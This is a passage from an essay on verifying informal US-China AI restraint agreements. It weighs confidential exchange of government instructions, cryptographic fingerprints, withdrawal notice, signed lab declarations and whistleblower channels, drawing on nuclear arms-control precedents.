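The government may also be unwilling to hand over the text it has. The text may reveal what the government fears most about its own models, or embarrass it if it promised voters it would win the AI race. The American government has told a court that its review framework is exempt from disclosure, so it would probably hesitate to give the text to Beijing.

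A government also cannot prove its firms' compliance without data that only the firms hold. In nuclear arms control, inspectors can presume that a state that blocks them is hiding something, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation in itself. An informal promise includes no agreed procedure that a government could be faulted for refusing. A government that says "we cannot make our companies tell you" may be lying or accurately describing its legal position.

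### Possible remedies

The two states could exchange their instructions in confidence. The American-Soviet commission that handled disputes under START, an earlier nuclear treaty, met several times a year, kept its proceedings confidential and shared the agreed outcomes with the agencies that needed them. The new US-China dialogue could do something similar, and exchanging the exact wording would have avoided the confusion over Bessent's three versions. To guard against backdating, each state could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its instruction, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. In a later dispute, the state could release the text, and its partner could confirm that the same document existed when the fingerprint was published. Neither measure would expose contrary guidance, because a state that meant to cheat could hand over the strict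 letter and keep the permissive one, or make the second request by telephone.

Advance notice of withdrawal is a smaller concession because it reveals nothing about a state's models. In the example above, 60 days' notice would warn the partner 60 days before the forbidden run started. The promise to give notice is as informal as the restraint itself, and a state planning a surprise would break both. Notice is most useful in the likelier case that a government changes its mind for domestic reasons and forgets to tell anyone abroad, or would rather not. If both sides chose to, they could send such notices through the incident channel agreed in September without further negotiation.

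Declarations by firms would give the partner something more specific to check. Every quarter, a named executive at each large lab could sign a statement of how many chips the company has, the largest model it trained, who has access to its unreleased models and whether any official had asked it to depart from the public pledge. Baker and colleagues base their whole scheme on declarations that others then verify, since a false entry about a data centre can conflict with a power reading or a staff interview. A company that obeys its government's private requests will presumably also sign what its government wants, so a declaration alone is weak evidence, though each signature on a false one adds another person who knows it is false.

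Staff may be the best source of evidence on promises that technical monitoring cannot check, because they know about limited releases, foreign customers and military contracts. In arms control, insiders revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations. Wasil and colleagues propose secure channels, legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers. They point to the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million, 20% of a $415 million settlement, after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

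An informant on a national AI programme risks much more than a banker does. A government can stop employees from contacting foreigners, and China already has travel curbs on leading AI staff. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular face-to-face interviews, so that talking to a verifier does not single anyone out. The interviews would need the government's consent. They also work less well when fewer people know the secret, and a private instruction may be known to only an official and two executives. The engineers would know that the lab was training a large model but might not know that officials had approved it. Their testimony would show that a breach had occurred, but not whether the lab or the government was responsible.

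### Does formality matter if conduct can be measured?

A sceptic could reply that most of this is irrelevant. If inspectors can count the chips and account for how they are used, it makes no difference whether the other state restrains its labs by statute or by private instruction, and without that ability a statute will not help, as the Biological Weapons Convention showed. On this view, diplomats should work on sensors and access and leave each government to manage its firms as it likes.

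The sceptic is mostly right about large training runs at known sites. A partner choosing between a published law and a working monitoring system should take the monitoring. But sensors measure only the past and the present, and a partner deciding whether to slow its own programme also needs to judge what will happen next year. A law that takes months to repeal in public gives some assurance about the future that an instruction given by telephone does not, provided that the government usually follows its own laws. Inspectors may also need a law to get access.

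The argument is weaker for releases, exports and military use, where nobody has a working monitoring system. A published rule cannot prove compliance there, but it can make a breach harder to hide because many more people know what is forbidden. An engineer might see a banned contract, a competitor might lose a sale, or a foreign customer might notice that the service still works. Under a secret rule, an employee could witness a breach without recognizing it.
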